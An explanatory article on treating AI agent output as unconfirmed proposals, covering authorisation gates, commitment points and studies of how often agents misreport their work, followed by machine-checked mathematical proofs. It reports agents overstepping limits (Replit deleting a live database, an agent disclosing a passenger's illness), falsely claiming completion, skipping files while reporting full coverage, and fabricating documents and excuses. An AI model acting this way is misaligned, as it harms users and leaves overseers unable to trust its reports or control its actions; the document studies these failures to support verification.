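# Treating AI Agent Output as a Proposal: How Agents' Claims Are Verified and Their Actions Authorised

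## Claims, proposed actions, and the difference between output and fact

An AI agent is a language model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so the model's output can change things outside the conversation. A chatbot without tools only produces text for someone to read, but an agent can also query a database, send an email, edit a file or move money. The model generates the text that triggers a payment in the same way as any other text. Its statements about the world and its own work tend to read equally well whether they are right or wrong. Treating agent output as a proposal means considering it unconfirmed until something outside the agent has checked the statement or permitted the action.

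### How text becomes an effect

Suppose an online shop runs an agent that handles refunds. A customer writes that her order, worth 240 euros, never came. The agent can look up the order, read the carrier's tracking record and start a refund. The shop's developers have described each operation to the model as a tool, with a name, a short explanation and a schema (a list of the inputs the tool accepts, such as an order number, an amount and an account). OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* includes issuing refunds for a lost order among its first examples of what a tool might do.

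The model cannot run the refund. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states, "The model never runs anything on its own." The model emits a structured request containing the tool's name and a set of arguments. The shop's program reads the arguments, calls the payment provider and sends the result back to the model as more text. The model then generates another request or a final answer, and the program repeats the cycle as long as requests keep coming. The money therefore leaves the shop only when ordinary code, which someone at the shop wrote and can change, acts on the words "refund 240 euros to this account". In the simplest version, that code runs every request it receives.

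Some tools bypass the shop's code. Anthropic runs web search, page fetching and code execution on its own servers, and the operation has usually finished by the time the developer's program sees the response. The developer therefore can't inspect each call before it runs, and mostly has to decide in advance whether to enable the tool at all.

The loop ends when the model writes a final answer. In OpenAI's guide, the sample answer includes the temperatures in Paris and Bogotá and a statement that the model has sent an email to Bob. The model generates that statement from whatever text the tools returned, and nothing in the loop checks it against the mail server.

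### What the refund agent produces

A *claim* is an agent's statement, about the world or about its own work, that nobody has checked yet. "The parcel was lost" is a claim about the world. An *action proposal* is a tool call or plan that the agent has produced but that has not yet been carried out, such as "refund 240 euros to this account". If the agent finishes by reporting "refund issued", that is a claim about its own work. Such reports deserve separate attention because they close the case. The customer stops writing and the staff move on, so if the refund was never sent, it may take weeks for anyone to notice.

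Such reports can also be too pessimistic. UT Austin's *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides, describes a July 2025 incident in which an agent on the coding platform Replit ran a destructive change against a live database belonging to SaaStr, a software business community, despite repeated instructions to leave the code alone. The change deleted records for about 1,200 executives and about 1,200 companies. The agent then said that a rollback was impossible, but the restore worked, so anyone who had believed the agent would have given up on recoverable data.

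An agent's claim can do damage even if the agent makes no tool call. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the case of Jake Moffatt, who consulted Air Canada's chatbot after his grandmother died. The chatbot told him that he could buy a full-fare ticket and claim a bereavement discount within 90 days. Moffatt relied on this and bought the ticket, but the airline had no such policy and refused the discount. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered the airline to pay him 812.02 Canadian dollars.

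### Is it true, and may it be done?

Agent output raises two questions that call for different kinds of evidence. Whether the carrier lost the parcel is a matter of fact, which anyone with access to the tracking record can check, whatever their seniority. Whether the shop may pay out 240 euros depends on who is entitled to decide that, and finding out what happened to the parcel doesn't settle it. In *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, Bhattarai and Vu (2026) argue that authorisation is a property of the setting in which a model runs, so the model cannot determine it from the text. For example, the sentence "refund this customer" looks the same whether the shop's manager wrote it or a stranger pasted it into a support ticket.

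An action proposal raises both questions because it also contains claims. "Refund 240 euros to this account" presupposes that the parcel is gone, that the order cost 240 euros and that the account is the right one.

Suppose a shop lets its agent refund any order marked as lost, up to 250 euros, to the account that paid for it, and sends everything else to a member of staff. The agent's claim can then be false even though the rule permits the refund, or true even though the rule doesn't, as in the following cases.

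| | The rule permits the refund | The rule does not permit it |
|---|---|---|
| **The carrier lost the parcel** | The shop pays what it owes | The loss is real, but the money would go to an account that did not pay for the order |
| **The customer has the parcel** | The order record wrongly shows a loss, and the shop loses 240 euros by following its own rule | A false story supports a payment that nobody allowed |

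The top right cell is easy to miss in practice because a reviewer can mistake an accurate claim for permission to act on it. A reviewer who confirms with the carrier that the parcel has vanished may feel that she has also confirmed the refund, including its payment to the customer's sister. TechRadar's *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund* reports a simulated case with the same structure. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked six assistants to recover a train fare after the claims deadline had passed and told them to try everything possible. Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, learned from a confidential email that the passenger's mother was ill and disclosed this to five organisations. The illness was real, but the passenger had not agreed to share it.

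The UT Austin slides state that an approval binds one exact effect and never a goal. By that rule, "try everything possible" did not authorise the disclosure, though one could argue otherwise. The rule seems right for anything consequential, because a person who approves a goal has not seen the steps and so cannot have weighed them. The same experiment also produced instances of the bottom right cell. When the bank required identity checks, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash invented reasons why the passenger could not complete them, first that she was overseas and later that she had poor reception in a remote place. Vals AI ran each model only once, in a single scenario, so the results show that these failures can happen but not how often.

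The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) gives an example of the bottom left cell, where a permitted action rests on a false claim. A customer asks for a new shipping address on account 123. Because of a typo in the support ticket, the agent updates account 132 instead, and the customer database returns "succeeded". The agent's credentials cover every account, so the software has no error to detect. A permission limited to one address change on account 123 would prevent the update. Sufficiently specific authorisation can therefore prevent some failures of this kind.

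Checking authorisation does not catch every false claim. If the tracking record is wrong, a permission that names the order, the sum and the account will still allow a 240-euro refund to a customer who already has the parcel. If the agent can also mark orders as lost, its own unchecked claim satisfies the condition in the shop's rule, so the agent decides both whether the parcel counts as lost and whether the refund is allowed. Bhattarai and Vu distinguish authorisation security, which means preventing actions that nobody permitted, from overall safety, which also covers harm done through permitted actions. They claim a guarantee only for authorisation security.

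### Verified fact, authorisation, commitment point

A *verified fact* is a claim that has passed a stated check against evidence the agent did not write. This condition excludes the agent's own saved notes, which it could later mistake for evidence. For example, a refund agent may save a note that the customer prefers payment to another account, then retrieve the note a week later and treat it as her request. *When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026), a test of customer-service agents with persistent memory, uses the label "authorized" for what the user directly supported or endorsed and "attested" for what the assistant merely asserted, which cannot establish what the user wants.

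Verifying a claim shows only that it passed a particular check. Suppose the shop counts a parcel as lost once the carrier has recorded no scan for ten days. The claim "the parcel was lost" can pass that check while the parcel sits in a neighbour's hallway. Written confirmation from the carrier after a search would be stronger evidence, but it will sometimes be wrong too. A claim can also become false after the check, since a parcel can turn up an hour later. The word "verified" is therefore most useful when it comes with the check and the time, as in "no scan for ten days, according to the carrier's record on Tuesday morning". The shop can then measure how often parcels counted as lost under this check turn up after all.

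An *authorisation* is a decision, by a person or a rule entitled to make it, that a particular action may go ahead. It is easy to confuse with weaker things. The UT Austin slides list four boundaries that a request has to cross:

- whether the receiving program can interpret the fields
- whether the objects it names exist
- whether this actor may request this effect
- whether a human accepted this exact effect

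A refund request can be well formed and refer to a real order, yet come from an agent that isn't authorised to issue refunds. OpenAI offers a strict mode that makes tool calls reliably match their schema, but it doesn't check whether the order exists or whether the agent has that authority.

The *commitment point* is the moment after the agent proposes an action and before the action takes effect. The term comes from *PROVISO* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which studies this moment because an external effect cannot be withdrawn once executed. A shop can ask for its 240 euros back, but that is a new request, and the customer may refuse. Before the commitment point has passed, a wrong proposal causes some delay and uses a little computing time. This point is the natural place for a gate, a component outside the model that allows, refuses or escalates each proposed action.

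Yan and colleagues also define which actions are admissible at that point. They divide everything the agent has read into trusted observations, which come from the user and the organisation that deployed the agent, and external observations, such as web pages, documents and tool output. Trusted observations must authorise the operation and its target, while the remaining arguments may draw on either source. In their example, a user asks an agent to pay an invoice to account B, but the invoice contains a line directing the payment to account C. The agent may take the amount from the invoice, but not the recipient. Anything the agent writes after reading external material, including its reasoning, also counts as external, so the agent can't make an instruction trusted by restating it.

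Under this rule, a customer's refund request can set the objective, but only the shop's policy can authorise the payment, because the customer is a user of the system who isn't entitled to spend the shop's money. A refund amount can also be supported by the order record and still be wrong, since the record itself may contain an error. Developers can reduce the risk of model errors by leaving less for the model to fill in. OpenAI advises that if the program already knows the order number from an earlier step, the refund tool should have no field for it, and the code should pass the number itself.

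### Older versions of the same separation

Computer security researchers developed this arrangement half a century ago for programs written by people. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) addressed a US Air Force problem in which users with different clearances, some of them possibly hostile, had to share one machine. Operating systems of the time ran to more than 100,000 instructions, which made it practically impossible to show that they were sound. Anderson proposed a *reference monitor*, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data or devices against what that program's user may do. It had to be tamper-proof, run on every attempt, and be small enough for people to analyse and test. This design appeals for agents because a language model is far harder to inspect than a 1972 operating system, while the code that decides on refunds can be short.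 In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder (1975) gave the second condition the name it still has, *complete mediation*, meaning that the system checks every access to every object for authority. They added that designers should be sceptical of saving time by reusing an earlier answer, because the authority may have changed since. Their glossary defines a principal, the entity that receives authorisations, as the unit of accountability in a computer system.

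Accounting has a simpler version, in which the person who requests a payment does not approve it, because a clerk who could do both could pay himself. This rule covers slightly more than the reference monitor does. A monitor checks a request against a list of permissions but does not check whether the data behind it are correct, whereas a conscientious approver also checks the invoice and whether the goods arrived. An organisation that installs only the monitor may still make a permitted payment for a parcel that was never lost.

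### The control problem in this sense

An organisation that runs agents has to settle who decides what counts as true and what gets carried out. This is a more mundane control problem than the one usually meant in writing on AI safety, which is how people could keep control of a superintelligence, a system far more capable than they are. The typo in the address ticket shows that the mundane problem can arise even when the agent is neither hostile nor brilliant. The agent is deciding what is true if the shop copies "the parcel was lost" into its order record without a check, and it is deciding what happens if the shop's code executes every tool call it receives. Both arrangements may well have come with the first working version of the software, without anyone at the shop choosing them.

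Solving the mundane problem of monitoring ordinary agents would not solve the older problem of controlling a superintelligence. A monitor works only while the program it monitors can neither alter it nor persuade its human operators to switch it off, and that assumption is hardest to defend for a superintelligence.

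## How often agents misreport their own work

When the shop's refund agent writes "refund issued", someone can check that claim against the payment provider's records. A *false success* is an agent's report that a task is complete when the state of the system shows that it is not. Researchers have counted false successes and similar misreports in simulated customer service, file reviews, browser tasks and real programming work. The rates they found range from 3% to 96%, mostly because they studied different tasks and divided by different totals.

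### False success, wrong answers, overclaiming and deception

A false success is narrower than a wrong answer. An agent that tells a customer the carrier lost her parcel when it is in a depot is wrong about the parcel, but may have described its own work accurately. *Overclaiming* is reporting more work or testing than the agent did. An agent that says it searched three carriers' records after opening only one has overclaimed, even if the parcel is lost and the customer gets her money.

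False success and overclaiming often coincide, but not always. If an agent sends a refund request, the payment provider answers "accepted", and the transfer then fails, "Refund issued" is a false success even though the agent did everything it says it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) defines overclaiming as asserting, in the final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in the agent's context contradicts. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) sets a stricter standard, requiring the agent to have some evidence for its claim. Under that standard, an agent whose test program crashed may not say that the tests pass, even if they would have.

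A false statement is deceptive only if the agent makes it in order to get somebody to believe it. Researchers can check for false success with a database and for overclaiming with a transcript (a log of every tool call and result), but they have no comparable record of a model's aims.

Some papers still call this misreporting "deception". *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "upward deception", taken from research on employees who hide bad news from their superiors. It formally defines the term as Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g), where g is the user's goal, R is the agent's final report, τ is the record of what happened, and Φ equals 1 for success and 0 for failure. The inequality holds whenever the report indicates success but the run failed, whether or not the agent intended to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026) uses much the same comparison but calls the result "completion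 unfaithfulness" to avoid the ambiguity of "deception".

Logs sometimes give stronger evidence of intent. In one of Guo and colleagues' tasks, the agent's search for a dose of the drug Xarelto printed "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose with a plausible explanation. Ignorance is a poor explanation, since the failed search was part of the text from which the model generated its answer. But a model that had learned to always fill in an answer would produce the same log without intending to mislead anyone.

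### Completion claims compared with the database

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of false success, using published runs from two benchmarks (standard sets of tasks with automatic scoring). In one of them, tau2-bench, agents handle simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, and a program checks whether the final database matches the state the task requires. Eight models, including Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, produced 9,876 runs, of which 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failures by searching the agents' closing messages for phrases such as "has been processed" or "I cannot". The agent claimed completion in 36% of failures and admitted the failure or handed the customer over in 44%, while the rest were ambiguous. Human readers agreed with the sorting in 91.5% of a sample of 200.

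GPT-5.2 claimed success in 13% of its failures, while Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, a model trained to reason at length before answering, did so in 79%. In its reasoning text, the Qwen model tended to generate reasons why the requested action should have worked, without looking up whether it had.

The share of failures that were false successes also varied by setting. It was 45% in the airline tasks and 47% in retail, but only 3% in telecom, where the simulated customer can independently check the result. An agent may find it harder to claim a phone is fixed when the customer can reply that it still has no signal. Advani offers this only as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only setting with such a check, had just 15 false successes, and differed from the others in other ways.

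On AppWorld, a benchmark of everyday tasks in email, payment, music and shopping apps, the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database field, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Separate tests check whether the apps' data changed as the task required. The agent had written "success" in 1,425 of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, or 75.8%. Advani excluded two of the four agent designs because they write "success" whatever happens, along with 3,120 runs in which the agent wrote no status. The models were older ones, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3. The figure covers only failed runs, so it doesn't mean that three quarters of all completion reports were false.

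### Reviews that skipped files

Smyth and colleagues tested whether an agent says so when it has done only part of a long but feasible job. They gave twelve recent models five file reviews, including a security audit of a billing service and a check of a collection of mathematical proofs. Eight of the models ran in their developers' own command-line products. All the files together fitted into each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), and the researchers did not break any tools. They used a lenient standard, counting a file as touched if even one line unique to it appeared in any tool result.

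In 67.9% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file untouched. In these incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed full coverage 52.8% of the time, did not mention the gap 27.5% of the time, and disclosed it 19.6% of the time. Smyth and colleagues call a report misleading if it falsely claims full coverage or omits the gap. By that definition, the share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

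An agent's measured rate of misreporting depends on whether leaving a gap unmentioned counts. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed full coverage in 9.8% of its incomplete reviews and didn't mention the gap in another 65.9%. Counting these omissions seems right when the task is to look at everything, because a reader will assume that a review covers the files she asked about. *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark of agents under pressure, contains a similar case from a music app. Claude Sonnet 4.5 added the songs the user wanted, abandoned the removals after a notice threatened its future eligibility, marked the task complete and reported only the additions.

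Agents that skipped files missed more of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted in the material. Those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects, against 32.4% for agents that touched every file. Agents that admitted to partial coverage missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that the remaining files still needed review. Requiring agents to delegate parts of the review to subagents (further agents that the main one starts) raised coverage but did not make the reports more candid. Depending on the model, between 83% and 100% of the delegated reviews that remained incomplete were misleading.

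The same thing happens outside the laboratory, though the evidence is more anecdotal. Nolan (2026), in *Advanced AI models are showing signs of laziness*, relays an account from the computer scientist Stuart Russell of a user who gave Claude Code 80 files to fix. The agent had opened only 11 of them when it reported all 80 as done and produced a full report to support the claim.

### Obstructed tasks and forged confirmations

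Guo and colleagues built 200 tasks that agents could not complete, in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and examined what eleven models from 2025 or earlier reported. In some tasks the file-reading tool was broken, and in others the file had nothing to do with the question. In a further group, the agent was told to download a document that did not exist or that it had no means of downloading, and in most cases then to do something with it. GPT-5 judged the agents' answers.

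Agents given a broken reading tool failed to report the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi-k2. When they were given an irrelevant file instead, the average was 76.4%. When the requested document did not exist, agents wrote a fake one, saved it and passed it off as the download in 45% of cases. The standard for this last figure was lenient, since the researchers counted an agent as honest if its answer or the fake file contained any hint that the content was synthetic.

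*Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (Yin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) tests browser agents against faults that a careful user can get round. The researchers ran each of 519 tasks twice, once on a normal copy of a website and once with a controlled fault, and scored each run by the website's final data. In one family of faults, the agent submits a form and the network returns a forged success response, but the server has changed nothing. Gemini 3.1 Pro completed a product return on the normal site. When it submitted the same return with this fault, it received the forged response and declared the task finished at the fifth step, without opening the order to check its status.

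Six agents that read web pages as text made 504 runs with forged confirmations and failed 70% of them. The same agents failed about 44% of tasks on the normal websites, averaged over the whole benchmark, so many of the 504 runs would probably have failed without the forgery. Across all types of fault, between 54% and 85% of the runs that an agent declared finished had failed, depending on the model. Yin and colleagues count a run as declared finished whenever the agent ends it itself, even if it doesn't claim success, so these figures are an upper limit on how often agents falsely claimed success. People coped better with the faults. Their first-attempt pass rate on a subset of 140 tasks fell by 10.0 percentage points, while the six agents' pass rate fell by an average of 22.9 points.

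### Reports from real coding work

The largest body of evidence on ordinary use comes from *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 software projects. The researchers used a language model to find episodes in which a developer visibly objected to something the agent had done, then a second pass to discard episodes that the conversation did not support. In 22.58% of the remaining 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported the status of its work, for example by saying that an upload or a set of tests had succeeded when the next message showed otherwise.

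That percentage is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It comes to roughly 3,600 episodes, so even if each occurred in a different session, fewer than 18% of sessions would contain one. The true number of misreports could be higher, because a developer who believed a false report had no reason to complain.

Tang and colleagues also found that objections per developer message declined between February 2025 and April 2026, while the share that concerned misreporting grew. But when they analysed code-editor and command-line sessions separately, the increase was not statistically significant in either. Command-line sessions have more misreporting and became more common in the later months, which may account for part of the overall increase.

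Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied what the false reports contain. They started from the misreporting episodes that Tang and colleagues had labelled, and kept those in which the user challenged a claim and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. Of the 339 claims they could classify by comparing them with the work records, 69.3% overstated what the work had achieved. Another 13.3% misdescribed an action, a number or a test result, 12.4% gave an unsupported technical explanation, and 8.3% credited real work to the wrong place or version (a claim could fall into more than one category).

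In one of their cases, an agent did substantial work but wrongly reported that it had finished the task. A user had asked it to update a pull request, which is a proposal to merge changes into a shared software project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests, all of which passed, pushed the result to a server and reported "Done". The user saw that the pull request still showed conflicts with the main version and challenged the agent. It inspected the settings and tried pushing to the branch name it expected, but the pull request did not change. It eventually discovered that its original push had succeeded but had gone to the project's main repository, whereas the pull request drew on a contributor's separate copy. The agent then pushed the merged work to that copy and confirmed that the pull request contained it and was ready to merge.

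Settling such a dispute took an average of 4.3 further user messages and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The medians were lower, at three messages and 5.6 minutes, so a few long disputes raised the averages.

The classified claims all come from disputes that ended in an admission, so they cannot show how common false reports are. Yang and colleagues therefore drew a separate sample of 435 work reports, whether or not anyone had complained about them, and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37.24%. This is probably the best available estimate for everyday coding agents, but it counts any unsupported claim about the work, however small. In another of their cases, an agent created all the new to-do items correctly but reported 14 pending items when there were 10.

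Users also report that agents misstate what they have done. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classifies users' accounts of delegated tasks that went wrong and puts misreported actions at 10.3%. One user found that an agent had not updated one of 15 files, although it said it had. People who write about failures online are self-selected, so these accounts show that users notice the problem but not how often it occurs.

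### What developers disclose

Developers describe such misreporting in their system cards, which they publish alongside a model to set out its tests and known risks. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and Sonnet 5 for "false completion claims" in their 2026 cards. The Opus 5 card states that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without verifying them. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours in coding traffic. Smyth and colleagues give no rates from these cards, and any rates would depend on each developer's own tasks and scoring.

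Nolan reports that OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that its coding agent Codex would sometimes falsely claim to have completed extremely difficult or impossible tasks, such as modifying code that did not exist. The 2026 results are harder to attribute to impossible requests, because every file in Smyth and colleagues' reviews was available to read.

### Why agents misreport

The most common explanation is that training rewards the appearance of completion. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the grader relies mainly on the final report, an agent that admits to skipping 20 files may score below one that claims to have read them all, so the model learns to claim work it hasn't done. Smyth and colleagues also describe how misreporting can arise even if the grader is not misled by false reports.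 If the training tasks were so easy that the model always did what it reported, training never distinguished doing the work from saying it was done, and false reports appear only when the work becomes tedious.

Smyth and colleagues did not test either account. They cite the best direct evidence, which is OpenAI's own diagnosis that its model o3 made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful. OpenAI had access to those graders, so its diagnosis deserves some weight, although nobody outside the company appears to have checked it. In Tang and colleagues' sessions, coding errors made up a shrinking share of complaints and misreporting a growing one. This trend fits the idea that training improves what graders can easily score, but it would also fit other explanations, including a change in what developers complain about.

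OpenAI responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Later results suggest that the benefit was narrow. GPT-5's system card also describes measures against deception. In Guo and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 never concealed that a requested document did not exist, but it failed to report a broken reading tool in 62.5% of cases and an irrelevant file in 75%. The GPT-5.6 models came out after the training on impossible tasks, and 93.6% of their incomplete file reviews were misleading. A model may learn to admit failure in situations that resemble its training without learning to report accurately in general.

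On AppWorld, agents reported success in 88.2% of their failures on the easiest tasks and in 70.1% on the hardest. If the effort of doing the work were the only reason for false claims, we would expect more of them on harder tasks. The difference may be due to the older models, or an agent that fails an easy task may have met no obstacle that would prompt it to report a failure. On the easiest tasks, agents that falsely claimed success had made 23 calls to the apps on average, while those that admitted failure had made 37.

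Aditya Singhal, a scientist at Amazon, told Nolan that developers train models to be concise to save computing costs, and that models that become too concise do less than users asked without reporting it. This could explain why an agent opens only 11 of 80 files, but not why it then reports opening all 80.

A second cause is that agents often do not check the system's state after acting. The forged confirmations test this most directly. The pull request went wrong similarly, because the agent relied on a successful push and did not open the pull request. In the AppWorld runs most typical of false success, the agent mostly read data, such as the payment history or the list of liked songs, changed nothing, and declared the task complete. Reading the relevant record back before reporting would expose many of these cases. It would help less with a skipped file, which leaves no changed record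 to read.

A third cause is tool failures that agents don't report, and the evidence on these conflicts. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) forced a model to call a tool that always returned something unusable, then classified its answer. They counted an answer as dishonest if it presented a value the tool had not supplied or gave a false reason for having none. Their main model was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their main results come from 688 questions on topics such as account balances and stock levels. When the tool returned an error status, the model never answered dishonestly under their standard prompt. When the tool returned "ok" with a blacked-out value, 45.3% of answers were dishonest. The rate across all types of failure was 14.1%.

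This evidence suggests that agents report errors when a tool returns an error message and miss those they have to infer. Guo and colleagues' results conflict with this, because their broken tools did return error messages and most agents still didn't mention them. *AgentDecept* also describes an email clean-up in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted nothing, and reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. Differences between the tasks may explain the conflicting results. Sethi and colleagues asked for one exact value from one tool, so the agent had nothing else to report once the tool failed. Guo and colleagues' agents could often guess, search the web or move on to the next part of the job.

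Both groups found that agents misreport less when the task gives them somewhere to record a failure. Many of Guo and colleagues' instructions required an answer in a fixed format, such as one option from a list. Removing that requirement lowered the rate of unreported failures from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model and to 52.5% for GLM-4.5, which had started at the same rate. Sethi and colleagues added a sentence requiring the model to state whether retrieval had succeeded or failed before it answered, and dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Some of what looks like concealment therefore comes from instructions that leave no place to report failure, and the people who write them can change that. Such instructions don't explain all of the misreporting, because about half of the failures still went unreported after Guo and colleagues removed the format requirement, and Smyth and colleagues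 explicitly asked agents in their prompts how they had scoped their reviews.

### From benchmark rates to ordinary use

A benchmark rate can be applied to other settings only if the reader knows what it is a share of. The share of all runs that end in a false report is the share that fail, multiplied by the share of those failures that the agent misreports. The table shows this calculation for two of the studies, counting an incomplete review as a failure, and as a misreported one if the agent doesn't say that it is incomplete.

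| Setting | Runs that failed | Misreported, among failures | Misreported, among all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advani, airline | 22% | 45% | 10% |
| Advani, retail | 22% | 47% | 10% |
| Advani, telecom | 11% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Smyth and colleagues, file reviews | 68% | 80% | 55% |

The failure rate depends heavily on how researchers chose the tasks. Guo and colleagues made every task impossible to complete as asked, and Sethi and colleagues made every tool call return nothing usable. Yin and colleagues added a fault to every website in the runs behind their headline figures. Smyth and colleagues used feasible tasks but designed them to require thorough reading, partly because simpler collections of files did not reliably produce the behaviour they were studying. These failure rates are therefore a poor guide to how often an agent would misreport its work in a shop whose payment system works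 nearly all the time.

The rate of misreporting among failures probably carries over better to ordinary work, because tools break and files go missing there too. But that rate ranged from 3% to 47% across settings within a single benchmark, and it varied even more between models. The field studies avoid artificial tasks, but they cover only developers who had agreed to make their sessions public, so private company projects are largely missing.

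Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 requests, fails on 50 of them, and reports success in 20 of those failures. These numbers are invented, but a 40% rate of misreporting among failures is well within the measured range. The shop receives 970 reports of "refund issued", of which 20, or about 2%, are false. Staff who spot-check a few dozen reports may well find nothing wrong, while 20 customers are still waiting for their refunds. If a better model halved the number of failures, the number of false reports would also halve, provided the agent was still as likely to misreport each failure.

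## Checking a claim before anyone relies on it

Of the invented shop's 970 reports of "refund issued", 20 are false. There are five main ways to check such a claim against evidence the agent did not write. Ranked roughly from the most certainty a pass gives to the least, they are machine-checked proof, reading the result back from the system that holds it, tests the agent did not write, comparison with a cited source, and expert judgement. The stronger checks tend to apply to narrower questions. A proof can establish whether the shop's refund code ever pays out more than a customer paid, but not whether a parcel is lost.

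### Machine-checked proof

A machine-checked proof consists of a formal statement of the claim and a chain of steps that leads to it, both written in code with exact rules. In Lean, a language that Microsoft developed in the early 2010s, a small program called the kernel checks every step against basic logical axioms and rejects the proof if it finds a gap. This check suits AI output well because the kernel applies the same rules whether the proof comes from a careful mathematician or from a model that makes things up. Lean has had bugs, as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* notes, but programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, and the same bug is unlikely to appear in two of them.

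OpenAI's release of 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026 shows how much difference a formal proof makes. An unreleased model produced them after OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems. According to Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs*, about 42% of the main results came with a Lean formalisation. For the rest, readers had only the written argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data and warned that some unformalised results could contain faults.

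OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) traces all three withdrawals to one sign error, which invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two depended on. The company also revised 14 more, repairing proofs and correcting statements. According to thezvi's *New Math from OpenAI*, the three withdrawn manuscripts came from a cluster without Lean proofs. This is one commentator's account, but it fits how Lean works, since its kernel would reject a step that fails because of a wrong sign.

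Reports differ on who found the error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* relays OpenAI's statement that an internal audit found it, while Infobae credits outside experts. Either way, the quick discovery of this error does not show how many remain. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but he also expects some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and worries most about the results without a Lean check.

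For an earlier batch of ten results, OpenAI formalised the proofs in Lean and took responsibility for their correctness in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*. The company has therefore published AI mathematics to two standards. Alex Townsend of Cornell University argued that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-checked manuscripts first in October, which would at least have kept the two groups of manuscripts separate.

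### Whether the formal statement is the intended one

The kernel checks that the proof establishes the formal statement, but somebody still has to decide whether that statement is the claim people care about.

A much larger proof shows how to do this well. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that he had found with the company's model Claude. The proof ran to about 17 million lines of Lean, far more than anyone could read. But the statement is short, and Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics, already defined the hypothesis. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) describes how reviewers used two independent tools to confirm that Alpöge's statement matched this definition exactly, which ruled out an easier theorem under the same name. Sutherland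 confirmed that the main theorems relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, which matters because an extra axiom could assume the conclusion. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* adds that several independent checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

OpenAI's work on Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, led to a dispute about what had been proved. The company announced in October that its model had proved that the theory exists, and a committee of physicists later released the Lean code. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on Columbia University's mathematics site, argues that the code proves only a weak form of existence, which the official description of the prize problem explicitly excludes. This is a hostile critic's reading. If it is right, the Lean proof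 is valid but the announcement is misleading, and rechecking the proof with Lean's kernel would not reveal the problem.

A formal proof can also differ from the paper it accompanies. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) illustrates this with the claim that p(x) = x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x ≥ −1. A user gave a chatbot a false proof, which factorised p(x) as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for the same argument in Lean. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof that used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1). The Lean proof establishes the claim, but the user's argument is still wrong.

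They found similar differences in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids. At one point the paper bounds the first m derivatives of a function using m + 4 derivatives of another. The closest result in the Lean code is weaker, because it needs m + 5, and it is proved differently. Bastounis and his co-authors don't claim that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs. Readers can therefore rely on the Lean code for the final theorem, provided the theorem is stated correctly there, but Lean may never have checked the intermediate results they take from the paper.

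Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no program could translate mathematical prose faithfully in every case, because resolving its ambiguities is harder than the halting problem (deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop). This is a worst-case result, so people can still check an individual translation carefully, which is easiest when they only need to compare one short statement with its translation.

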